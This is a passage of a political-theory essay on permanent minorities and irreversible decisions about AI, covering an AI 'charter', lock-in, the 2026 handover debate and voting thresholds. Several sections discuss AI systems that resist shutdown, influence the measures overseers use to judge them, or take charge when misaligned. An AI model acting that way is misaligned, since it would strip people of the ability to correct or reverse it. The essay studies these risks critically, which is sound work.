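A designer still has to make this choice when a remedy sounds generally protective. A bill of rights could prevent oppression and still leave the aesthetes losing every vote. Guaranteeing groups a proportional share of wins would help the aesthetes, but also groups with vile aims. Saunders says that a society may want to shut out the Ku Klux Klan because its policies are unjust, not because it has few members. So a designer who guarantees wins also needs to limit what a group can win.

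Su would have the state require public justification, in which the majority must answer the minority with reasons. This would constrain the majority very little, perhaps too little, because its members could give their reasons and then vote as before. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that inequality between groups may matter especially in societies with a history of injustice between them, and B's invented history includes no such injustice.

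*Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* treats equal status and equal power as separate concerns that can conflict. On this account, giving some people more power than others can serve political equality, as it may for permanent minorities, but anyone who proposes this has a special burden to justify it.

### Whether frequent referendums dissolve the problem

Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues against Abizadeh that it may not be necessary to depart from majority rule. He proposes frequent referendums under simple majority rule. Everyone has many identities, so a member of a language minority may also be a parent, a tenant, a cyclist or a Catholic. Different identities matter on different questions, so Stojanović argues that nobody will always be in the majority or always in the minority. He thinks the problem of persistent minorities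 is worst where people vote only to elect representatives every few years. One reason may be that a vote for a party is a vote on all its policies at once, whereas a referendum lets people form a different alliance for each question.

He claims this only under certain conditions, including that referendums are frequent and a structural part of the political system. The argument also seems to require that the questions divide people in different ways, and that voters decide each one separately instead of following one loyalty throughout. In Ingham and Kolodny's example, white and black voters hold referendums constantly, yet the same million people lose each time because race determines every vote.

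A group also has to win on questions that matter to it. Stojanović could be right that members of every group will win something, and a language minority could still lose every vote on schools. Frequent referendums may therefore keep a group from losing often without protecting what matters most to it. They cannot help much with a charter, because his argument relies on a long series of votes and a charter ends the series.

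### A practical test

A designer could combine these points into a test for ordinary decisions. The test should start by naming the group, before anyone looks at who lost. In a city of 100,000 voters who each have an even chance of losing each vote, about 98 will lose ten in a row by luck, so anyone who searches the record for losers will find some. Defining the group by language, region or occupation avoids this problem. If the members share only an opinion, the designer can name the group first and count only later votes.

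The group's members then divide 100 points among the coming questions according to how much each matters to them. A fixed total limits exaggeration, because every point they put on one question comes off another. After ten votes, the designer counts the wins and the points attached to them. These invented records show why both are necessary:

| Group | Votes won out of ten | Points won out of 100 | Who defeated it |
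|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0 | 0 | The same people every time |
| A language minority | 6 | 20 | The same people on schools, courts and broadcasting |
| A small party | 2 | 30 | A different coalition each time |

The language minority wins most of its votes but is persistently outvoted on what matters to it. The small party wins less often, but nothing in its record suggests a fixed majority against it. The designer should also ask whether each win would have happened without the group's votes. If so, the win shows only that the majority happened to agree with the group.

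Comparing a group's record with chance helps rule out bad luck. A voter with even odds of winning each vote would lose ten in a row about once in 1,000 tries, at least nine of ten about once in 93, and at least eight of ten about once in 18. Ten votes are enough to identify a group that loses nearly everything, but two wins in ten could easily be luck. A bloc of 40 people that always votes together provides ten observations over ten votes, not 400.

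Losses too frequent to be luck may still have a harmless cause, such as an unpopular opinion, so the designer also has to look at who else lost. Saunders, citing Anthony McGann among others, reports general agreement that majority rule is easiest to defend where many divisions cut across one another. The American founder James Madison expected the many interests in a large republic to prevent a lasting and oppressive majority. Su is less confident, because large differences in wealth, education and tradition can separate some groups sharply from everyone else. The designer can check by counting how many members of the majority ever sided with the group on a question to which the group had given many points. If almost none did in ten votes, the division probably isn't cross-cutting.

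The test describes a group's past, and a group with a poor record may still have good prospects. Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, uses a forward-looking definition, in which the group's interests consistently conflict with the majority's and its members cannot reasonably expect to win the majority over through politics. A group that has lost ten votes by steadily shrinking margins would not fit this definition.

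### Whether AI divides people along stable lines

In the charter example, B was a stable group before anyone proposed the charter. Whether a group like B really exists on AI issues depends on how the same people answer several questions over time, which the totals from a single poll cannot show. The 2026 survey that Mousicos reported found that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This suggests which side would lose a referendum on that question, but it doesn't show whether the same people would also lose votes about AI in schools or weapons, or whether they already lose most votes about taxes and religion.

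Several polls cannot show whether a minority is persistent if each reports only its own total. Suppose polls on three AI questions each find 40 percent of people on the smaller side. If the same people are on the smaller side each time, 40 percent lose on all three questions. If the answers are unrelated, about 6 percent do. The smaller sides could also overlap so little that nobody loses on all three. The published totals would be the same in all three cases. A designer needs each respondent's answers to all the questions, along with their party, religion, region and occupation, from a survey repeated over several years.

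Opinions about AI may not yet follow older political loyalties, because AI is a newer political subject than religion or taxation, but they could start to if parties took opposite sides. The German voters whom Blais, Bol and Plescia surveyed reacted strongly to which party governed, and people might come to judge an AI policy by who proposed it. A designer who has only a majority figure from one survey shouldn't assume that a persistent minority on AI exists, or that it doesn't.

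### How one permanent vote can create a permanent loser

The test can also fail to identify a group that is about to lose permanently. Suppose the 40 people who oppose the charter have never formed a group before. Each of them won five of nine earlier votes of equal importance, with different allies from vote to vote. In the loser's calculation, with a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent result was worth 10 to the winners and an ordinary one 1. If the charter counts as ten ordinary votes, losing it cuts each opponent's share of wins from 56 percent (five of nine) to 26 percent (five of nineteen). Because the charter covers all public institutions, the opponents will have few later votes in which to recover.

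A group's voting record may not show that it will become a persistent minority, because a single irreversible decision can make it one. Ingham and Kolodny describe a pop star whose fans are a majority for only one day, when a vote is held on declaring a holiday in the star's honour. Their example is meant to show that the power of numbers, if it exists, doesn't require a lasting majority. A one-day majority can do little harm by declaring a holiday, but if it adopts a charter that nobody can amend, its opponents lose permanently, even if half of the majority has lost interest by the following week.

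So a designer should apply the test to the proposal as well as to the record, by listing who would lose if it passed and which later votes those people could still win. B could object before the vote that it had no real chance. The new losers may have had as good a chance as anyone, but they could object that no later vote can help them, as could A's members if they changed their minds.

Christiano's reasoning would seem to cover all of them, because none would be able to influence the law. His remedies for persistent minorities are partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. Under the charter, these would have to be in place before the vote, since nobody would have the authority to grant them afterwards.

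## How to tell whether an AI decision can be undone

Whether the charter would make its opponents permanent losers depends on whether anyone could undo it. A parliament can repeal a law and still have to live with its effects, as with West German nuclear power. Voters could repeal an amendable version of the charter and find that nobody remembered how to run public institutions without the AI system. So a designer has to check separately that the law permits a reversal, that the effects are reversible, and that people will still be able to carry the reversal out.

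### The law, the effects and the people

An AI decision can be legally reversible even if its main effect is permanent. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download and run the model. The company can withdraw it the next day, and a parliament can ban it, but neither can retrieve the copies on other people's computers.

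A decision can also be legally permanent but reversible in practice. Suppose two countries sign a treaty that bans AI systems from launching nuclear weapons and doesn't allow amendment or withdrawal. No lawful act could end the ban, but engineers could undo its effects fairly quickly by connecting AI systems to the launch controls.

Suppose a country lets an AI system assess everybody's taxes, and its parliament renews the arrangement every year. The law permits a return to human assessors, and a neighbouring country still uses them, so people can clearly do the work. But after twenty years the country's assessors have retired and nobody has trained successors. Parliament could vote to end the arrangement and then be unable to collect taxes.

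People may also never reverse a decision even though they could. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) treats this as a central case of lock-in, in which the people in power could change their views and remake society but won't. For a similar reason, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines lock-in by how predictable the future has become. A feature of the world is locked in from a certain moment if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. They avoid a definition based on ability because it is hard to say what options a being has if its makers designed it not to want a change. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument.

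Whether a decision can be reversed matters to someone designing a vote, and so does who can reverse it. If only group A's leaders can reverse the charter, and they don't want to, the option to reverse it doesn't help group B.

### How AI decisions could become permanent

The clearest case of an AI decision that cannot be undone is deploying a system that people cannot switch off. Legal permission to shut a system down is useless if the system can prevent it, so Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, also requires a technical guarantee. Researchers call a system that accepts correction and shutdown "corrigible". Rost finds it paradoxical that a corrigible system far more capable than its overseers would accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it values them, but that assumes a solution to the alignment problem of giving AI systems the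 goals their makers intend. Or its design might make the limits impossible to evade, but nobody has shown how to do this at that level of capability.

Rost also asks how well people could oversee a system that understands far more than they do. He imagines one with authority over a limited field, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must renew its authority periodically, and the system is at least trying to do its job. He tests it for legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, freedom from arbitrary power, limited scope, and resilience when something goes wrong, and finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutional design might solve the problems with limited scope and resilience, but he thinks political theory does not yet have an answer for legitimacy and freedom from arbitrary power.

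Oversight normally relies on several checks, so if one is weak, the others can make up for it. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, for example, legislators can still question its governors and compare inflation with the target, and governments can replace the governors. Rost argues that these checks fail together when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, because each relies on overseers who can judge performance for themselves.

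Rost's conclusion depends on a gap that he assumes. People can judge some results without following the reasoning behind them, just as passengers know whether trains are late. Rost replies that a sufficiently capable system could influence the very measures people use to judge it. He considers only a single system and accepts that several checking one another might do better. Still, his argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to make the charter reversible by adding a renewal clause, since the system he imagines already has one.

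A handover can also become permanent if it replaces the people who might have resisted it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even dictators rely on soldiers and officials, who can desert them. A ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy has much less to fear. If the charter's AI system ran the police, later opponents could neither repeal the charter nor bring it down by refusing to enforce it.

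AI could also preserve a fixed constitution. In MacAskill's essay, a dominant power trains a system to understand and enforce the text, gives it control of the police and army, and stores copies in several places. The power periodically restarts an original copy to check that the working systems still have the same goals. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty similarly if each could verify that the other's military systems would obey it. Such a treaty might prevent a war, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it could also remain in force after both countries regretted it.

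Early claims on resources can last without any AI enforcement. Russia expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and it still benefits from that land after several changes of regime. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something similar in space, where most of the Sun's energy goes. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. If a settled star system is easier to defend than to attack, the first to arrive could keep it indefinitely. Such settlement is a distant prospect, but the rules for it may come sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly sixty years.

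A society can come to depend on AI without ever deciding to. Each office, company and army may hand some of its work to AI because the system does it better or because a rival has already done so. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that competition could drive this process whether or not it makes people better off. Each step may be sensible and easy to reverse. The country in the tax example could have gone back to human assessors after one year but not after twenty, and it held no vote at the point when that changed. A rule requiring a special vote for irreversible decisions would therefore miss this case.

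### The argument for very long lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could make lock-in last far longer than any past regime. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim only that very long lock-in is feasible, and leave open how likely it is. The steps are as follows:

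1. An institution could preserve its founders' values exactly. A written text leaves readers guessing what its authors would have thought about new problems, whereas a stored AI system could answer questions about them. Keeping many copies protects the data against errors.
2. AI systems could do all the institution's essential work in accordance with those values. The founders would have to solve the alignment problem, but only for systems of about human ability, and they could afford slow and expensive methods.
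3. The institution could stop its systems' goals from drifting. It could reset them often, have less experienced copies supervise them, and put difficult cases to many fresh copies that had received the facts in different ways.
4. If the institution began with uncontested military and economic power, no rebel or natural disaster would be likely to destroy it. It could produce as many loyal AI systems as it needed to watch for threats.
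5. It could therefore pursue its goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation or ran out of resources.

A calculation shows why they are confident about the first step. Suppose the institution keeps seven copies of a record in different places, and each has a 1 percent chance of damage between inspections. If the copies are damaged independently, the chance that four or more are damaged at once, leaving no sound majority, is about 1 in 3 million. They are also confident about the fourth step, given its assumption of dominance. They are less certain about the second and third, which depend on how AI systems acquire and keep their goals.

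Past regimes ended because of conquest, rebellion, new technology or the death of their leaders, and AI could arguably remove all these causes. Death may matter less than the others, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

A long-lasting institution can still give voters a say. Finnveden and his co-authors think it might be good to have one that resists every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. This resembles the one permanent rule that Kelsen's theory could allow, which keeps later votes possible. But voting would protect people less if those in power could also choose the voters' values. MacAskill expects people to be able to design the preferences of AI minds, and perhaps of their own children, so a country could hold elections forever and always get the same result.

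MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human discussion and institutions would speed up much less. At that rate, a parliament elected for four years would face forty years of change. They argue against leaving every problem to later, wiser AI advisers, because a small group may control those advisers by then. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and some bargains are possible only before anyone knows who will hold power.

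MacAskill's later essay adds that a regime can become permanent in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use them to become secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 10 percent chance of losing power in its first period. If the risk stays the same, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly fall eventually. If it halves the risk in each new period, it has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. A designer should therefore ask whether any temporary measure would help its supporters win the next vote on it.

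### Reasons for doubt

Rivals could end a locked-in regime. A country that froze its laws might fall behind countries that kept experimenting, and the argument that a regime could last millions of years assumes it has no serious rival. MacAskill replies that one country or alliance may come to dominate the rest, or that defence may become so much easier than attack that even weak states survive. But competition would help B little, since it would end the charter through decline or conquest without giving B another vote. Competition might even make the charter more likely to pass, if A's members feared that their society would otherwise fall behind.

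Drift in values is harder to rule out. An AI system has to keep learning to be useful, and its goals may not be separate from the rest of what it learns. Finnveden and his co-authors answer that an institution could, in the extreme, ban new philosophical ideas that might cast doubt on its principles. The ban would probably prevent drift, but it would make lock-in much less attractive to founders who care whether their principles are true.

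The systems might also fail, but that wouldn't necessarily return control to voters. If the charter's system broke down after several decades, people would have neither the system nor the institutions it had replaced. If it pursued goals of its own, it might keep its power. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if nobody solves the alignment problem, it is more likely that misaligned AI systems will end up in charge than that ordinary politics will continue.

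Many experts doubt that AI will ever be this powerful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose holders expect AI to do much of the work people do now, but not to give one country unbeatable military power or overturn existing politics. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger lies in the people who control the software. If she is right, the argument for million-year lock-in loses its main premise, but released weights and lost skills would remain a problem because neither requires superintelligence.

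### The handover debate of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about the idea of a handover. In October the blogger Connor Williams argued that support for a handover was mainstream in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety research and to Anthropic. In November Sam Altman called for people to keep authority over their future, and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, published a warning against a handover. Wang wrote that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, and he urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with Wang's main point but objected that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it slow down.

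Mills (2026) set off the dispute over Anthropic's views on 25 November with the news report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report claimed that some employees associated with Dario Amodei believe people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Mills also cited an old company slide disclosed in a lawsuit. Obsolete attributes the slide to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and quotes its description of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

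NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints at length Amodei's reply, which compared rule by AI with autocracy. He thinks people should not give up self-government for efficiency or security, even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts. He said he would have openly advocated a handover to AI if he believed in one, as he has with other unpopular views. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he also said that no single decision-maker should determine how much autonomy AI systems get, and dismissed some of his rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based" positioning.

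Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours a handover, with even more support inside the companies. But Teslo's figure is one writer's estimate for a whole field, and Mills relied on unnamed sources. The slide is several years old and does not explain how such a utopia would work. Amodei had obvious political reasons to deny the charge, but critics can now hold him to his public denial. The evidence makes it likely that some people at Anthropic favour a handover, but it does not establish that Amodei does.

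Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest defence of a handover to AI. He distinguishes it from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans or override their interests, which he rejects. He regards the state as a provider of services such as public order, and sees no reason in principle why aligned AI systems shouldn't provide them. He also argues, more practically, that democracy survives partly because soldiers would refuse to serve a tyrant, so if AI systems replace the soldiers, whoever commands those systems could seize power. He proposes AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy. Bolder versions of a handover include an AI system running for president and a parliament in which each citizen has an AI representative and can override its vote.

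These proposals differ in how easily people could reverse them. Voters could remove an AI president at the next election, provided they could still judge its record. Alexander grants that a decision to use AI soldiers loyal to democracy would be harder to reverse than one to use human soldiers. The AI soldiers' loyalty could keep future elections safe, but if they took democracy to mean majority rule alone, they would enforce the charter against B.

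The critic Garrison Lovely, who wrote Obsolete, sees some merit in using machines where they are more effective at achieving what everybody wants, but he objects to a few technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently. Amodei likewise separates governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds these questions increasingly hard to separate. Tax assessment, for example, is a task but also part of governing.

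### Five questions for a proposal

A designer can test a proposal by asking who could reverse it, how, until when, and with how much money and effort, and whether those people would still understand enough to do it. The table applies these questions to the charter, to a released open-weight model, and to a model constitution, similar to Claude's, that voters approve for two years.

| Question | Two-year model constitution | Released open-weight model | The charter |
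|---|---|---|---|
| Who could reverse it? | The voters, if the company must obey them | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Nobody, lawfully |
| By what act? | Rejecting renewal and retraining or replacing the model | A ban could reduce use but not recall copies | Shutting the system down in breach of the charter |
| At what cost? | A new round of training and some disruption | Searching private computers worldwide | Rebuilding all public institutions |
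| Until when? | The renewal vote, or earlier if users or later models come to depend on it | The first download | Until the system can resist, or too few people can replace it |
| Would they understand enough? | Probably, if independent experts can test the model | Yes, but this wouldn't retrieve the copies | Less each year |

The model constitution looks safest, but two years could be a long time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September and speeds up work on the next model. If a model's values influence the models it helps to build, a vote to replace the constitution might come too late to remove those values. Nobody has shown that this happens. A shorter term would reduce the risk but leave less time for public debate. Obsolete quotes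 Amodei as saying that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that legislation is too slow for this today.

The released model is the hardest of the three cases to reverse, but it may not be the most worrying. An old model that nobody uses can't be recalled either, but it does little harm. A designer therefore has to weigh how much the lasting effects matter, because otherwise even publishing a textbook would require a special procedure.

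For the charter, the last two questions matter most. Suppose that 15 percent of the people who can run public institutions without the AI system leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. About 52 percent would remain after four years, and about 20 percent after ten. A review after ten years would give voters a legal way to end the charter, but only a fifth of the necessary staff would be left. Training replacements would help, and so would a regular exercise in which staff run each institution for a week without the AI system. Staff who can't manage a week could hardly take over permanently after a vote to end the charter.

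## Deciding which AI choices are constitutional

The charter is easy to classify because nobody could undo it. Most proposals about AI are harder, and a designer has to classify them before applying most remedies for permanent losers. If group B could veto every public decision that involved AI, it could block a school's choice of homework software, and the government would struggle to get anything done. If B could veto only the decisions that group A agreed were exceptional, A could call the charter ordinary and the veto would be worthless.

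A designer therefore needs a line between ordinary choices, which a simple majority can settle, and constitutional choices, which set the basic rules or rights under which people make later choices. Nova Scotia shows what can happen without one. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, an advisory opinion from 1998, describes how the colony's premier got its assembly to pass a resolution in favour of joining the Canadian federation. In the elections of September 1867, about two months after the union began, opponents of the federation won 18 of Nova Scotia's 19 federal seats and 36 of its 38 provincial seats. They asked the British government to let the province leave, but it refused because New Brunswick had joined in reliance on Nova Scotia and the federation's members had already taken on large obligations. An ordinary assembly vote had led to a union that voters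 could not undo at their first opportunity.

### Four tests

One way to identify constitutional choices is by subject. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls identified two kinds of "constitutional essentials": the general structure of government, including the scope of majority rule, and the equal basic rights that majorities must respect, such as the right to vote and freedom of conscience. His aim was to have citizens justify their votes on these matters with reasons that people of other faiths and philosophies could accept, not to design a voting procedure. But he also warned that frequent disputes over the structure of government raise the stakes of politics and create distrust, which is a reason to keep that structure out of ordinary party competition.

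The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman looked instead at how deeply the public was involved. In the first volume of *We the People* (1991), he distinguished normal politics, in which politicians decide with little public involvement, from rare periods when a movement wins lasting public support for new basic rules. His main examples are the American founding, the reconstruction after the Civil War and the New Deal of the 1930s. This sets a demanding standard for approving a basic change but is a poor way to recognise one, because a change that nobody notices would count as normal politics. Deep public involvement also doesn't protect B, since A's members could campaign passionately for the charter.

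A designer could also sort decisions by permanence, using the five questions about who could reverse them and how. This method fits the case against majority rule most closely, provided that it doesn't treat trivial decisions with lasting effects as constitutional.

*The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation*, by the sociologist Urfalino, offers a further test, beginning with a dispute at the University of California. In August 1950, the university's governing board voted 12 to 10 to dismiss 31 professors who had refused to take an anti-communist oath. A month earlier, it had voted 10 to 9 against dismissals, and the change depended largely on who was present. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz, who had also refused the oath, argued that a majority could dismiss a professor for incompetence because competence was already a condition of the job, but could not add a political condition because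 this would change what kind of institution the university was.

Urfalino concludes that a majority decision binds the minority only if the voters form a collective body with purposes of its own, such as a parliament or a nation. The decision must also not call into question the members' attachment to that body, and their votes must result from deliberation, so that the outcome could have been different. A designer could apply the attachment requirement to citizens by asking whether a decision threatens the losers' standing as equal members. This test is narrower than Urfalino's wording, but without some narrowing, the losers of almost any dispute about immigration or marriage could claim that the majority had changed the nature of their country.

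The requirement of deliberation also matters to B. Urfalino thinks that if no argument could change voters' preferences, the losers can reasonably ask for a fair share instead of another majority vote. He discusses legal scholar Lani Guinier's example of a mostly white Chicago high school where students voted for the songs at their final-year dance. The black students lost so consistently that they organised their own dance. Urfalino says the school was sharing out a benefit, which majority rule does badly. Choosing which languages a public chatbot should speak similarly calls for a fair division, but the government doesn't have to treat every such choice as constitutional.

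### Applying the tests to five AI choices

The government is considering five choices: a rule restricting exports of the advanced chips used to train AI, a law requiring developers to get a licence before releasing powerful models, a ban on building superintelligence, a model constitution for the AI systems used in public services, and a handover like the charter. The table shows whether each would count as constitutional under each test.

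| Choice | Subject matter | Public mobilisation | Permanence | Equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export rule | No | Unlikely | Partly, since nobody can easily recall exported chips | No |
| Licensing law | No | Unlikely | Only for licences that allow irreversible releases | No, if the criteria are fair |
| Ban on superintelligence | Probably not | Possibly | No, if later voters can repeal it | No |
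| Model constitution for public services | Partly | Unlikely | Not at first | Depends on its contents |
| Handover | Yes | Only if the public notices | Yes | Yes |

The tests mostly agree about a handover proposed openly as a charter. They are less reliable for a gradual handover, as in the tax example, because there may be no public campaign and the formal structure of government may look the same throughout. A designer would have to apply the permanence test to all the steps together.

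The ban on superintelligence produces a sharper disagreement. It is probably the policy most likely to attract a mass movement, so it could become constitutional under Ackerman's test. But a later parliament could repeal the ban, and the people who lost the vote would still be equal citizens. Lifting the ban might be much harder to undo if developers then built a system that nobody could switch off. So a designer should classify the proposal rather than the topic, and may need a special procedure for lifting a ban but not for imposing one. Supporters of faster development could object that years of lost medical progress are permanent too. They are right, and how much weight those losses deserve depends partly on which policy counts as doing nothing.

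The name "model constitution" does not determine which of the document's clauses are constitutional. A clause about how politely a chatbot should answer questions about rubbish collection is ordinary. A clause requiring a system used to advise social workers to treat B's religious upbringing of children as neglect would threaten B's equal standing, even if parliament could change it the following year. Few people would read the document, so a test based on mobilisation would miss that clause. A designer could send clauses that threaten equal standing through the special procedure and leave the rest to a simple majority.

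Export rules and licensing laws are mostly ordinary choices rather than constitutional ones, although their effects can last. A country that lifts restrictions on chip exports cannot easily get the chips back, while one that imposes them may encourage a rival to build its own chip industry. But the size of these effects is uncertain, and treating every export rule as constitutional would make trade policy very difficult. Licensing is easier to divide, because parliament could pass the law by simple majority while requiring a special procedure for a licence to publish the weights of an especially dangerous model.

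It seems best to treat an important decision as constitutional if it is permanent or threatens the losers' equal standing. Rawls's list of subjects is useful for spotting such decisions early. Ackerman's standard works better as a condition for approving a constitutional change than as a way of identifying one. This approach will sometimes give special protection to a decision that turns out to be harmless, but the mistake of treating a harmful decision as ordinary may be impossible to correct.

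### What votes on secession and membership show

Secession is a useful precedent because it changes who belongs to a political community and is hard to reverse. Governments have handled it, and the related question of European Union (EU) membership, in very different ways.

| Vote | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec sovereignty, 1995 | No threshold accepted by both governments | 49.4 percent in favour |
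| Montenegro's independence, 2006 | 55 percent of votes and turnout of at least half | 55.5 percent in favour |
| UK leaving the EU, 2016 | No special threshold, and legally advisory | 51.9 percent in favour |
| Alberta starting a separation process, 2026 | Non-binding | About 24 percent in favour, in an unofficial count |

After the narrow Quebec result, the federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave by its own decision. In August 1998 the judges unanimously said it could not. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, they also held that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave on a clear question. Secession would still require a constitutional amendment.

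The judges gave three reasons for preventing a simple majority from changing a constitution: protecting basic rights, helping vulnerable minorities preserve their identities, and stopping one level of government from taking another's powers. These reasons support the tests of subject matter and equal standing, and none of them depends on whether a decision is permanent. The judges also rejected the argument that a people who founded a constitution by consent must be free to leave by majority vote. They said constitutional rules bind a province by "defining the majority which must be consulted" before anyone changes the basic balance of power.

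This reply is more persuasive for some groups than others. Requiring negotiation protects English speakers and indigenous peoples inside Quebec, who could lose a provincial vote on independence. But French-speaking Quebecers are themselves a minority within Canada, and the judges acknowledged that the constitutional changes of 1982 bound Quebec even though its government had refused to agree to them. A rule that protects one minority can therefore make it harder for another to escape. A designer would have to check whether a special procedure for AI decisions had the same effect on a group like B.

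In *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (2000), usually called the Clarity Act, the Parliament of Canada gave its own House of Commons the job of deciding whether a referendum question on secession is clear before the vote, and whether the majority is clear afterward. The Act sets no percentage. The House takes into account the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it considers relevant. Quebec's legislature responded with its own law, under which half the valid votes plus one is enough, so two elected bodies have claimed the right to define the same majority.

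Montenegro's leaders avoided this problem by accepting the 55 percent threshold before the vote, after a proposal from an EU envoy. Supporters of independence cleared it by only about 2,000 votes. With 54 percent they would have lost to the smaller side, but under a rule everyone knew beforehand. The British parliament set no special threshold for the EU referendum, and the government treated the 51.9 percent vote to leave as decisive. In Scotland, 62 percent voted to remain. Britain could apply to rejoin, but it would need the consent of all existing members and might not recover its old terms.

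Albertans voted in October 2026 on whether to begin a process that could lead to a binding referendum on separation. NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Referendum Results* (2026) reported 386,557 unofficial votes for beginning the process and 1,213,088 for remaining in Canada. A two-stage vote like this could give people time to reconsider a proposed handover. But the first vote may not show what people would choose in the second. According to KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), some people who wanted another referendum were expressing frustration with the federal government and didn't want to leave Canada.

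### Who decides which rule applies

Separating constitutional choices from ordinary ones requires someone to decide which kind each proposal is. If a simple majority decides, A's 60 members can classify the charter as ordinary and then pass it. If classifying a proposal as ordinary requires 67 of the 100 votes, any 34 people can force the special procedure on every proposal. In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked, "How is the rule itself chosen?" The same difficulty arises here, because someone must also decide how many votes the classification needs.

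People tend to prefer rules that favour their own side. Before Britain's referendum on EU membership, a Leave supporter who expected to lose started a petition for a second vote if the winning side received less than 60 percent on a turnout below 75 percent. After his side won, millions signed the petition, most of them presumably opponents of the result.

A protective rule is also weak if a smaller majority than it requires can remove it. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, give the example of California, where school bonds needed a two-thirds vote until 2000. That year, voters lowered the requirement to 55 percent in a ballot that needed only a simple majority. The change passed with 53.4 percent, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one. New Zealand's electoral law has a similar gap. Changing the voting age requires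 three-quarters of parliament or a majority in a referendum, but this requirement does not cover the section that imposes it, so a simple majority in parliament could legally repeal that section first.

Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule "self-stable" if no other rule has enough support to replace it under the existing rule. In their model, voters choose a rule before they know what the next proposal will be. Each voter knows only how likely she is to want change, and she prefers the rule that gives her the best chance of getting the outcome she wants.

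In one example with ten voters, four are cautious and favour change 1 percent of the time, while the other six favour it 99 percent of the time. The six would most like to require only four votes to pass a proposal, because if exactly four people support it, each of the six has about a two-in-three chance of being among them. The cautious voters would most like to require eight votes, because if only seven people support a proposal, each cautious voter has about a three-in-four chance of being against it.

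| Votes needed for change | Who wants a different rule? | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten want to raise it | Yes |
| 4 | Four cautious voters want to raise it | Yes, with four votes |
| 5 or 6 | Six pro-change voters want to lower it | Yes, with six votes |
| 7 | Six want to lower it, four want to raise it | No, neither group has seven votes |
| 8 | Six want to lower it | No |
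| 9 or 10 | All ten want to lower it | Yes |

Only requirements of seven or eight votes are self-stable, so simple majority rule, which requires six here, is not. With 100 people, A as the pro-change group and B as the cautious one, the same calculation makes every requirement from 61 to 80 votes self-stable. A would prefer to require only 31. Barbera and Jackson point out that such low thresholds normally cause trouble because the losers can use them to reverse the decision, but that some decisions, such as declaring war, cannot be reversed. Under a 31-vote rule, 31 people could pass the charter and the other 69 could not repeal it.

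Some societies have no self-stable rule of this simple kind, and Barbera and Jackson give an example with only five voters. Using one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule can solve the problem. In their model, simple majority rule is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity, although that gives every voter a veto over reform. The more familiar arrangement, which requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds to change the rule, can fail. In a society of 16, with 11 voters who nearly always want change and five who rarely do, the 11 have the two-thirds needed to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a simple majority.

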